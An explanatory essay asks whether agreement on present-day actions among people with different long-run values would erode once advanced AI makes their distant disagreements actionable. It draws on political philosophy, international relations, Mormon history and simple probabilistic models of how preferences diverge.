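# Whether agreement on immediate actions erodes as AI makes distant value disagreements actionable

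## What is the worry, and what would count as erosion?

People who disagree about what the far future should contain often agree about what to do this year. Catholics, socialists and utilitarians can all work for decades to provide clean water and prevent child deaths without agreeing on what a perfect world would look like. One explanation is that nothing they do this year settles the far future. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that capable AI will change that, because whoever controls it may be able to allocate vast resources, design new kinds of minds and lock in institutions for a very long time. People who cooperate today might then find reasons to stop.

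Suppose two donors, Ruth and Ivan, both pay for research into a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Ruth thinks the long-run future should hold as many blissful minds as matter and energy can support, most of them running on computers. Ivan thinks it should belong to human beings living recognisably human lives, and that a universe full of contented software would be a waste at best. They have an *immediate agreement* about the cure, which means agreement on what to do now among people whose ultimate values differ. They also have a *distant value disagreement*, which is a disagreement about what the long run should be like, such as which minds should exist or who should own what. So far this disagreement has not got in the way of the research, because people can run a clinical trial without deciding which minds should exist in the far future.

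A disagreement is *actionable* when a choice now open depends on it, and *idle* otherwise. The philosopher William James used "idle" in much this way in his 1907 lecture *What Pragmatism Means*. His camping party had split evenly over whether a man goes round a squirrel if he circles its tree while the squirrel keeps the trunk between them. James asked what practical difference either answer would make to anyone, and where he could trace none he called the dispute idle. He borrowed a second example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who imagined people arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise.

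The elf party and the brownie party will never face a choice that depends on which word is right, because their two words mark no difference in the world. Ruth and Ivan, however, want very different worlds and lack only the means to bring them about. If someone supplies the means, their dispute becomes actionable without either of them changing their mind.

Their agreement on the cure could then be either a *plateau* or a *truce*. A plateau is agreement that would survive a change in options and power, while a truce lasts only as long as neither side can do better by leaving it. They look the same from outside, since both donors fund the cure in either case. Asking the donors may not help much either, because people who have never had the power to settle the far future may not know what they would do with it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point about society at large in *An even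 deeper atheism* (2024). People might or might not like what their neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators, but the present way of living together "involves a heavy dose of not having to find out". He adds that this is partly deliberate, and cites checks and balances. So a truce need not be fragile, since some are backed by constitutions and courts.

### Two ways for agreement to erode

"Erosion" could mean either of two things here, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the other.

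Sometimes the old agreement survives and new disputes arise beside it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe such a case in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine two moral views, each with its own ordered list of improvements to the world. Both lists start with easily curable diseases and go on to extreme poverty, so the two camps can work together for a long time. Eventually they run out of shared items, and pursuing a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other. Neither camp has reason to regret the cures, and Ruth and Ivan would fund the same research again.

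In the more serious case, the old agreement breaks down because one party now sees today's act as affecting who decides later. Suppose the most promising route to the cure is a large AI system that would be built by a company whose leaders share Ruth's hopes for the future. The system would also give that company an advantage in shaping what comes next. Ivan may then stop paying, even though he wants the cure as much as he ever did.

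A career that begins in medical research can lead to decisions about power. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he began as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, and joined AI in 2014 because he believed it would be the most effective way to speed up that work. He soon concluded that AI would also bring serious risks. Amodei now heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, quotes that line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and disagrees. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume as slowly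 as possible without losing to it.

This example is only partial, because the two men disagree mostly about facts, especially how many years it would take to make very powerful AI safe, and neither wants to lose to China. Still, both judge a decision about this winter's research partly by who would end up in control.

People who start to disagree about the rights of digital minds, for example, have reached a question they had not faced before, but they have not necessarily given up anything they used to share. Evidence that they had would be a party withdrawing from an act whose immediate benefit has not changed, because of what the act does to later control. If Ivan drops the cure because the trials failed, his agreement with Ruth has not eroded in this sense. The two kinds of erosion can overlap, though, because anyone who foresees a later disagreement has a reason to care now about who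 will be in control when it arrives.

Scholars of international relations have long studied a problem similar to the second kind, which they call relative gains. The Open University's *Relative gains*, a teaching text, quotes Kenneth Waltz's claim that even large benefits to both sides will not bring states to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". On this account, China and the United States might each give up economic growth that trade would have brought them. Ivan reasons in the same way as Waltz's states, although they fear for their security and he fears for what the future will contain.

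Earlier work mostly traced the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic theories of cooperation to different assumptions about what states want. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a simple game-theoretic model to tie a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces. For the donors, this means that gaining more power to affect each other's future is enough to make their cooperation fail, even if neither becomes more fanatical.

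### A condition for support

A small formula makes the second kind of erosion more exact. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A party supports an act if

b + p × d × V > 0

Here b is the act's immediate benefit to that party, and p is the chance that someone actually gets to make the distant choice. The act changes the party's chance of controlling that choice by d, and V is what control is worth to the party, in the same units as b.

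Say the cure is worth 10 to Ivan. Funding it through Ruth's friends lowers his side's chance of control by two percentage points, so d = −0.02, and he values control at 10,000. If p is 0.001, his expected loss is 0.001 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 0.2. He keeps 9.8 of his 10 and signs. If p rises to 0.1 the loss is 20, and he refuses. The tipping point lies where the loss equals the benefit, at p = 10 ÷ (0.02 × 10,000) = 0.05. Ruth gains the two points that Ivan loses, and if she values the cure and control as he does, the same rise in p makes her keener:

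| Chance that the distant choice becomes real (p) | Total for Ivan | Total for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 30 |

Ivan learns nothing new about the disease between the first row and the last, and his values don't change. Ruth may well read his withdrawal as indifference to the sick.

The formula also makes the difference between a plateau and a truce clearer. Since p cannot exceed 1, Ivan can expect to lose at most 0.02 × V. If he valued control at less than 500, that loss would stay below 10, and he would back the cure even if the distant choice were certain to come. His agreement would then be a plateau, at least with respect to changes in p. Because he values control at 10,000, his agreement was a truce all along, though nobody could have told that from his conduct while p was 0.001.

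AI could change every term. It could raise p by making the distant choice possible. It could raise the size of d, because in a close race a small push can change who comes first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei describes American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. AI could also raise V. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both favour good health today, but expect the lives they would design to look less and less alike as technology allows finer optimisation. Losing control to the other side would then be worse. Raising b, the remaining term, would have the opposite effect to the other three changes. If AI made the research ten times as valuable, b would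 be 100 and Ivan's tipping point would move from 0.05 to 0.5.

Trade could also keep Ivan in the agreement. At p = 0.1 he is 10 short and Ruth is 30 ahead, so there is room for a deal. If she can guarantee his side a little more than half of the influence it would have lost through the project, his loss falls below 10 and he signs again. A bargain might instead reduce what is at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people with common-sense values keeping the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, take the other reachable galaxies. If one galaxy is nearly enough for Ivan, he loses little by giving up the rest. Either deal depends on whether he can rely on Ruth's promise once her side is stronger. Political scientists call it a *commitment problem* when a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep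 it.

The sign of d may also be uncertain. If Ivan thinks the project is as likely to raise his chance of control by two points as to lower it by two, the expected effect is zero and he is left with his 10, whatever the value of p. This uncertainty may be the main reason agreement on immediate actions holds today. Someone with *linear values* counts each further unit of resources as much as the last, and so might put V at a trillion. With d at −0.02, that person would refuse the cure once p exceeded one in two billion. Yet utilitarians with roughly these values do give to medical charities. A likely reason is that nobody can tell how an Alzheimer's drug would affect who controls distant galaxies. Better forecasts could remove that ignorance, which is why Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers bargains between rivals who do not yet know which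 of them will come out ahead.

The formula leaves out a lot. Many people would think it monstrous to withhold a cure because of a two-point shift in the control of galaxies, even if the formula favored withholding it, and a change in p would not matter to someone who funds medicine out of duty. Losing relative power is also often harmless. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that ordinary population growth dilutes everyone's share of power by adding people with other values, and doubts that a world of 800 million would serve anyone's interests better than a world of 8 billion. In this case, d is negative but tiny and b is large. The worry applies only to acts for which d is not tiny, and so far only a few present-day decisions, most of them about AI itself, plausibly qualify.

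### How real the distant choice looks in late 2026

Nobody has measured p. AI systems in late 2026 write software, prove theorems and carry out long technical jobs with little supervision, and companies plan to use them to speed up research on AI safety. Amodei writes that the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of a model depend on how developers build and test their systems. His company delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and *alignment*, the match between what a system aims at and what its makers intend. Avery Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. The head of an AI company has an interest in making its products sound momentous, but that interest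 does not easily explain delaying the next one. Lifland, who does not sell AI models, is already planning for a government that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. These developments do not give anyone control of a galaxy, but they make it reasonable to put p well above one in two billion.

At least one distant question has also begun to turn into policy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes restrictions on grabbing resources beyond Earth. These range from banning ownership of certain kinds of resources to requiring several countries to approve a claim first. Some of the proposed agreements would take effect only after the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. People drafting such a rule would be writing it for the moment when p jumps. Voting on it would mean making a choice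 now about who should own what in the far future, which is enough to make that disagreement actionable.

### The main writers

Much of the vocabulary is older than the AI debate. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished a *modus vivendi*, a peace that rests on a balance of power, from an *overlapping consensus*, one that each side supports on the basis of its own values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases where people agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it.

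Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future steered by AIs with goals even slightly different from human ones could be almost worthless. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this view treats AIs as alien and seeks too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith took up the objection and asked whether Yudkowsky's argument, if it works, also sets humans against one another. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, had already suggested that moral systems agree in familiar cases and diverge at the extremes. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection will bring most people to the same values and put more hope in trade.

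Carlsmith himself thinks a great many people would make a decent job of the future, and he suspects the trouble is less their values than the prospect of anyone holding total power. He also takes seriously the complaint, from people who expect AI to kill everybody, that arguing over whose values it should serve is like fighting over a poisoned banana. Such a large shared danger would make b enormous for both Ruth and Ivan and keep them allied. Carlsmith grants that talking about whose values will win can divide people and spur a race. He still thinks the question needs asking, partly because people have long lived alongside others whose values they do not share, but have no such history with AI.

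## Why do people with different ultimate values agree about so much today?

Ruth and Ivan agree about the Alzheimer's cure, and probably also about clean water, literacy and keeping the peace. People with such different hopes agree so widely for several reasons, and how long their agreement lasts depends partly on which reasons apply. Most real agreements probably rest on more than one.

### Shared means and shared priorities

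Some goods help with almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, give health, wealth and autonomy as examples. People can want these goods for very different purposes, without thinking them good in themselves. If this is why people agree, we can expect them to keep agreeing while these goods are scarce, and to begin disagreeing once they have enough and turn to what they wanted the goods for.

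Some of these goods support agreement better than others. Ivan can be glad that Ruth is healthy, because her health has very little effect on what the far future contains. He has more reason to worry about her wealth, since she could spend it on data centres full of blissful minds. Both of them value money, but they may still disagree about who should have it. They might also fight over a large stock of AI chips, because it would be useful to both of them.

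People may also share their first priorities, even when they want those things for their own sake. Their agreement would then last until they had achieved those shared priorities, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse think could be very far from today's world. But this assumes that people can address their priorities in order. Suppose Ruth's priorities are disease, then poverty, then digital minds, while Ivan's are disease, then poverty, then keeping the Earth under human control. If a company learns to make digital minds while many people are still poor, Ruth and Ivan will face their third priorities with the first two unfinished. They could still work together on poverty, but they would be arguing about digital minds at the same time.

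People's values may also be closer than their arguments suggest. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. Suppose one of them fears that relatives will put pressure on the old and the sick. Good evidence from countries that allow euthanasia ought to bring the two closer, so agreement of this kind should grow as people learn more. If the evidence was reassuring and she still objected, the dispute was at least partly about values all along. But ignorance can also hide a disagreement about values. Nobody can tell how a new drug would affect the control of distant galaxies, so people who disagree about who should control them may still agree about the drug.

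### Conformity and the end of Mormon polygamy

Some of this agreement may be superficial. People who voice or act on very unusual moral views risk disapproval and make it harder for others to trade or cooperate with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that outward conformity often turns into real belief eventually. One of their examples is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890.

From the early 1840s, members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints regarded plural marriage, the marriage of one man to several women, as a commandment from God. The US government tried to stamp it out, as the Church describes in *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage* (2016). An 1882 law made living with more than one wife punishable by six months in prison. An 1887 law dissolved the Church's corporation and ordered it to forfeit its property above $50,000. At first this hardened the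 members' resolve, and in the late 1880s most of the senior leaders were in hiding or in prison.

The historian Edward Leo Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, gives most weight to an 1890 Supreme Court decision. It let Idaho deny the vote to Church members who believed in plural marriage but did not practise it, and Congress was considering a bill to do the same nationwide. Federal officials were also looking for a way to seize the Church's four temples. The president of one temple noted that keeping them mattered more than continuing plural marriage "for the present".

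In September 1890 the president of the LDS Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would submit to the laws against plural marriage and urge members to do the same. The next year he asked them whether it was wiser to continue the practice and lose the temples and their leaders' freedom, or to stop and keep both. But in the addresses printed with *Official Declaration 1*, he says that God commanded the change, and that otherwise he would have let the temples go and gone to prison himself.

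Many leaders at first thought he had only "suspended" plural marriage, which is close to a truce in the sense used here. One of them, Joseph F. Smith, wrote to one of his plural wives that the announcement did not affect them at all. An incomplete Church ledger lists 315 marriages performed outside the temples between October 1890 and September 1903. Of these, 25 were plural, and most of those took place in Mexico. The Church did not threaten to excommunicate anyone who entered a new plural marriage until 1904, when Smith was its president.

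A century later, Mormons' agreement with other Americans in rejecting polygamy looks sincere. *Polygamy's becoming more acceptable. Is this the Sister Wives effect* (Religion News Service, 2017) cites a 2012 study in which 86% of Mormons disapproved of polygamy, a larger share than disapproved of abortion. In a 2016 survey of 1,155 Mormons, just under 15% called polygamy morally acceptable, and Mormons now approve of it less than other Americans do.

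So agreement that begins under threat can outlast the threat. Part of the change may be due to who stayed, since the Church expelled people who openly continued plural marriage, and some of them founded their own groups. The government also used prison and confiscation, which are much harsher than the loss of trade and goodwill that most dissenters face. Still, the case suggests that the age of a norm matters. If Congress had repealed its laws in 1895, plural marriage might well have returned, but a repeal today would probably change few Mormons' minds.

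Even old and broad agreement can change quickly. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 83% of Americans found birth control morally acceptable in May 2026. This is still a large majority, but it is a record low and at least six points below the previous year's figure.

### Agreeing on the case and leaving the theory alone

Judges on the same court have to decide who wins a case whether or not they share a philosophy. Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that they do this through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on the result and a narrow reason for it without settling the deeper principles. People outside the courts also agree on laws without having to convert each other to their own reasons. One person supports a law to protect endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature, another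 because he wants stable ecosystems, and a third because some obscure species may yield a medicine.

One of his legal examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners would have disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to aim at deterrence, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to the amount of crime. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, explained that the commission gave up on both theories. It based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences and gave specific reasons where it departed from them.

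Sunstein gives seven reasons for valuing such agreements. They let people who differ on principles reach decisions and help them live together with some mutual respect. They reflect the variety of human values better than a single grand theory would. They also reduce how much the losing side loses, leave room for moral views to change, and suit people with little time. They fit a legal system bound by its past decisions.

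His point about losing matters most for disagreements over the far future. When judges avoid large theories, he writes, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because their convictions may still prevail in another case. That only helps if there is another case. If a single decision permanently allocated the galaxies, the losing side would lose far more, and would have little reason to keep its deepest principles out of the argument.

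Sunstein doesn't think shallow agreement is always best. He notes that the commission may have carried ignorance or prejudice from past sentences into its guidelines. He thinks judges should go deeper when they cannot otherwise decide a case, or when the argument for a broader theory is so strong that judges with different outlooks ought to accept it. He also thinks people should challenge one another's basic commitments when these rest on a clear error of fact or logic, or deny the dignity of some human beings. He sees no presumption against large theories in democratic politics, and cites their role in the Civil War and the women's movement.

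Ruth and Ivan could agree to wait before deciding whether digital minds should vote, if events allow it. But they probably couldn't find narrow grounds for a decision either way, because it would depend on what they think such minds are and what those minds are owed.

### A proposal for AI policy

In 2021 two AI policy researchers proposed that their field use Sunstein's idea. They saw a loose split between people who worried about harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, and people who worried about much more powerful systems in the future. They thought the differences were often exaggerated, and that the two camps would have more influence on governments if they worked together. Both might support limits on tools that let the authorities shape what citizens see and think, one because it worried about surveillance today and the other because a ruling group could use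 such tools to keep its values in force indefinitely. The camps might also cooperate on disinformation, military AI and the publication of easily misused research.

The researchers recommended this approach for disagreements that people cannot settle soon, where practical action is urgent. They acknowledged that others might dispute whether AI policy met either condition. They also saw several ways the approach could fail. AI might change so much that an agreement fails in a way nobody foresaw, because the parties never examined its basis. An early agreement on one policy might end discussions that would have led both camps to prefer a better one. The parties might also agree only that developers should be "responsible", which commits nobody to anything. Sunstein describes legislators doing much the same when they require regulation to be "feasible" and leave officials to work out what that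 means.

For these reasons, the researchers regarded such agreements as a stopgap. Berg (2019) is more hopeful. In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, she argues that people can use these agreements to make progress over time, as long as they give up on a complete theory of the ideal society.

The cooperation has been patchy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter drew attention away from harms already under way. In 2025, however, child-safety campaigners and groups worried about catastrophic AI both opposed a plan in Congress to restrict state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The proposal had recommended narrow, concrete aims of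 this sort, though the two camps would probably have arrived at this one without any theory.

### How the same judgment can hide different reasons

If agreements break at points nobody has examined, it would help to find those points in advance. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to think about this. It is a formal argument that draws on earlier studies, with no new experiment, and it separates how far apart two people's answers are from how differently they picture the subject. Researchers can compare answers by looking at the probability each person gives to a claim. To compare how people picture the subject, they can ask each person how similar or closely linked various items are, then compare the ratings. One earlier study did this with political concepts such as gay rights and gun ownership.

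Two people can give the same answers and still picture the subject very differently. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII disagreed about whether the Sun or the Earth was at the centre of the universe. But the rival models of the time predicted nearly the same positions for the planets, so the two men would have seemed to agree if asked only for the date of the next eclipse. Most observations of the stars could not show which model was right, though the cycles of Venus could. Similarly, two people can both support compulsory vaccination as long as they trust the institutions involved, even if one credits vaccines to scientific research and the other to companies seeking profit. A scandal at a drug company might divide them.

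Giving both people the same information does not always help. If one expects a source to be truthful and the other expects it to mislead, the same statement will move their beliefs in opposite directions. Oktar and colleagues therefore recommend looking for evidence that bears on the difference between the two pictures. They do not estimate how much everyday agreement hides such differences, and their examples are mostly about beliefs rather than ultimate values, but the idea extends fairly easily to values. Asking about the cure will never distinguish Ruth from Ivan, but they would at least give different answers about what to do with a spare galaxy.

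### Which kinds of agreement depend on limited options

More powerful technology threatens some of these sources of agreement much more directly than others.

| Why people agree | Does it depend on limited options? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared means | Largely | People have enough and turn to their separate ends |
| Shared first priorities | Yes | The shared items run out, or later items become possible early |
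| Similar values behind disputes about facts | No | Evidence reveals that the values differ after all |
| Conformity | No, it depends on pressure | Dissent becomes cheap before the norm has turned into belief |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | Partly | A decision is final, or too broad for narrow reasons |
| Dependence on peace and trade | No | One side can win cheaply or supply itself |

Dependence on peace and trade may well outlast scarcity. However rich Ruth's and Ivan's sides became, a war between them would destroy things that both could use, and they could gain from trade as long as each had something the other wanted. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human labour to have no economic value in a world with sufficiently advanced AI. A rich group with its own AI workforce, factories and defences might then have little need of its neighbours' goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse also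 suggest that the wish to trade more easily and avoid war may be one reason why moral views around the world have grown closer. A state that no longer feared war or needed trade would lose that reason to conform.

Some agreement doesn't depend on outside conditions, because people share some ultimate values. Ruth and Ivan probably both think it is bad in itself for a woman to forget who her children are. New technology would give them no reason to change their minds about that, even if they still disagreed about much else.

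## Why might greater capability pull similar values apart?

Even people who share most of their values may want very different things once they have many more options. The argument for this starts from Gregory Lewis's observation in *Why the tails come apart* (2014) that when two qualities are correlated, the person with the most of one is rarely the person with the most of the other. Good tennis players tend to serve fast, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. The average NBA basketball player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league.

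Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above. The ten are richer on average, but because there are so few of them, probably none is also exceptionally conscientious. A few of the 500 probably are, and one of those can easily end up richer than any of the ten. So the richest person is very intelligent but probably not the most intelligent, even though extra intelligence never reduces anyone's wealth in this model.

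Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* extends the idea from people to concepts such as happiness. Scandinavians score highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin Americans score highest when the question is how much positive emotion people feel, and the top countries are in Africa when it is how meaningful life is. Everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. But Alexander thinks people learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these, which don't settle what matters most to happiness. Two people could give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and still disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

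He thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put moral rules first all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because no one finds a moral system plausible unless it fits such judgements. He suggests that, taken to the limit, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religion would have everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map.

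These are caricatures, but Carlsmith gives an example with views that people actually hold. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways, read the same blogs, and would both support better pain relief. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

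### Pleasure and satisfied preferences

The theories of wellbeing mentioned earlier provide a less drastic case. Hedonists think a life goes well if it feels good, and preference theorists think it goes well if the person gets what they want. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the companion to *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call the present agreement between the two theories a contingent fact about our world. Money and health serve both goals, and people usually feel better when they get what they want.

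Someone designing a new kind of mind could break that connection. She could make a mind that feels constant bliss and wants almost nothing, which is roughly where MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the pursuit of pleasure to lead. Or she could make a mind that wants only for a certain lamp to stay on, and feels very little when it does. A hedonist might want to make trillions of the blissful minds and see no point in making the others. On a simple preference theory, the minds that care about the lamp have everything they want, while the blissful minds have hardly any wants to satisfy. Someone who also values knowledge and friendship for their own sake might think both projects a terrible waste.

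Hedonists who also care about fairness or keeping promises might not want a universe of blissful software. But if hedonists and preference theorists did follow their theories that far, they would disagree about nearly everything they built.

### How much does the other side lose?

Two people can have different favourites without seriously disagreeing. Suppose Ruth and Ivan each score a set of options, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each person's scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Greater capability gives them more options to choose from.

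With two options, they have the same favourite about 86% of the time. At this correlation, the chance falls to about half with 67 options, according to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

If Ruth chooses among ten options, her favourite scores about 1.54 on her scale on average. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for such maximums, which puts the average near 3.24 for a thousand options and just under 4.9 for a million. Because the correlation is 0.9, Ivan scores her choice at 0.9 times her own score on average. His own favourite would score as high for him, on average, as hers does for her, so her choice falls short of his best by a tenth of that score.

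| Number of options | Score of the best option for the chooser | Shortfall for the other side | Other side's typical share of its best, if value grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.49 | 23% |

Ivan's shortfall roughly triples as the number of options grows from ten to a million. But he still gets 90% of his best score. Ruth's choice from a million options gives him about 4.4, far more than the 1.54 he would have got by choosing from ten himself. If nothing else mattered, he would have little reason to fear Ruth's growing power.

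In the last column of the table, an option's value is e raised to three times its score, rather than the score itself, so each extra point makes an option about 20 times as good. Ivan's typical share of his own best (the geometric average) then falls from 63% to 23%. He still gains in absolute terms, because Ruth's choice from a million options is worth thousands of times as much to him as his own choice from ten. But his loss from not choosing for himself, which is V (the worth of control) in the earlier formula, grows more than 40,000-fold.

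The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With a million options, Ivan would keep about 61% of his best option's value if each point multiplied value by e (about 2.7) instead of by 20. He would keep about 86% if the correlation were 0.99 and each point still multiplied value by 20, as in the table.

The effect of greater capability also depends on whether the gap between a measure and the real goal follows a bell curve. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. AI researchers study it because they train systems on imperfect measures of what they want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers cases where the gap can occasionally be huge. As those rare gaps grow relative to the variation in the goal itself, pushing hard on the measure goes from helpful to useless, then harmful.

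In Ruth and Ivan's case, the gap is the difference between their scores. If Ruth gives extremely high scores to some rare options that Ivan doesn't care for, a thorough search will find them, and her score will be almost no guide to whether he will like the result. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that when extreme scores are rare enough, picking the best of a limited number of options avoids the most severe collapse.

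Extremes can also go together. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* uses the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a film star and a governor. If success in each field were independent, we would not expect anyone like him to exist. But his physique and fame got him into films, and his films helped him into politics. Different kinds of good could be linked in a similar way. If the deepest pleasures turned out to require friendship and understanding, a hedonist's ideal world would contain much that other people value. This may well be true of humans, but it is less clear for minds designed from scratch.

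### Are the best futures a narrow target?

The strong conclusion, that each side would lose most of what it cares about if the other side chose, holds only if value is concentrated in rare outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that it is. They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best that humanity could realistically achieve, and claim that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures would qualify. By their definition, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if you would give it up for a coin toss between the best future and human extinction.

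In one of their arguments, value is the product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. With five factors that each fall at random between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future in the top one in a thousand may be worth only about 0.48. A small disagreement can therefore greatly lower the value one person gives to another's preferred future. For example, Ruth's favourite future might score 1 on four of Ivan's five factors but 0.05 on the last, because it has hardly any biological humans. Ivan would value that future at 0.05 if he multiplied the factors, compared with 0.81 if he averaged them.

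MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources. On these views, even an excellent civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would also have to use those galaxies in a very particular way, since they expect the best uses of matter to produce far more value than nearly all others. As evidence, they point to wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, where a few cases far exceed the rest. They also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

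City sizes are weak evidence about what is good in itself. The survey is more relevant, but it relies on people comparing memories, and a ratio of two is much smaller than the argument requires. The argument from design is better, because evolution didn't shape human brains to produce as much pleasure, or as much of anything else people value, as their atoms allow. It would be a coincidence if they came close to the maximum.

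MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nearly ideal future is also hard to reach on most moral views that put a ceiling on how good the future can be, although a ceiling ought to make it easier. If a view sets separate ceilings for good things and bad things, a single star system full of suffering could spoil a future with 10²² good ones. A nearly ideal future is easy to reach if a view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. They find such views implausible, partly because a tiny shift in a vast balance of good and bad could then turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one.

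Many people would probably accept that oddity, or never notice it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little suffering. They admit that their conclusion isn't obvious, because it implies preferring a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Anyone who would refuse that gamble and take the common-sense utopia values it at more than 60% of the best future. For that person the target is wide, at least for now. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider only views that can rank any two prospects consistently, but many people may have no settled opinion about whether a galaxy of one kind of mind is better than a galaxy of another.

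The type of difference matters as well as its size. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile rests on examples such as a future without boredom or without consciousness. As Carlsmith notes, the researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are rather special ways for values to be "slightly different". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a similar dispute over formal models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which pursuing a goal that omits one thing people care about always ends in catastrophe. Neth replied that their model doesn't cover another kind of wrong goal, one that responds to everything people care about but in a simplified way.

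Human disagreements can be about how to weigh the same things or about whether something counts at all. Two hedonists who weigh intense pleasures differently against long-lasting ones still respond to the same things, and each might be fairly content in the other's ideal world. Ivan and Ruth's disagreement is much closer to the second kind, because Ivan's scheme gives no credit to the digital minds that Ruth wants most, and Ruth doesn't care whether anyone in the future is biological.

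### Would people go to extremes?

These calculations assume that people pick the best option on their own scale, but people usually stop at something good enough. If Ruth and Ivan would each be happy with any option in their own top tenth, Ivan's average shortfall when Ruth chooses is about 0.18, whether they have ten thousand options or ten million. More capability would then make good options easier to find without increasing Ivan's shortfall.

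Many people might also dislike the extremes of their own theories. Alexander says his moral intuitions tell him to follow all the theories at once, so he finds the extremes repugnant. He says utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. Once it is easy, a utilitarian has to choose between making as many happy people as possible and making none, and he thinks both look awful. A person like this would probably use great power with some restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar point formally, proving that a very capable system pursuing an imperfect goal causes catastrophe unless its designers have specified the goal in enormous detail. The same system can improve on the present if they limit its capabilities enough.

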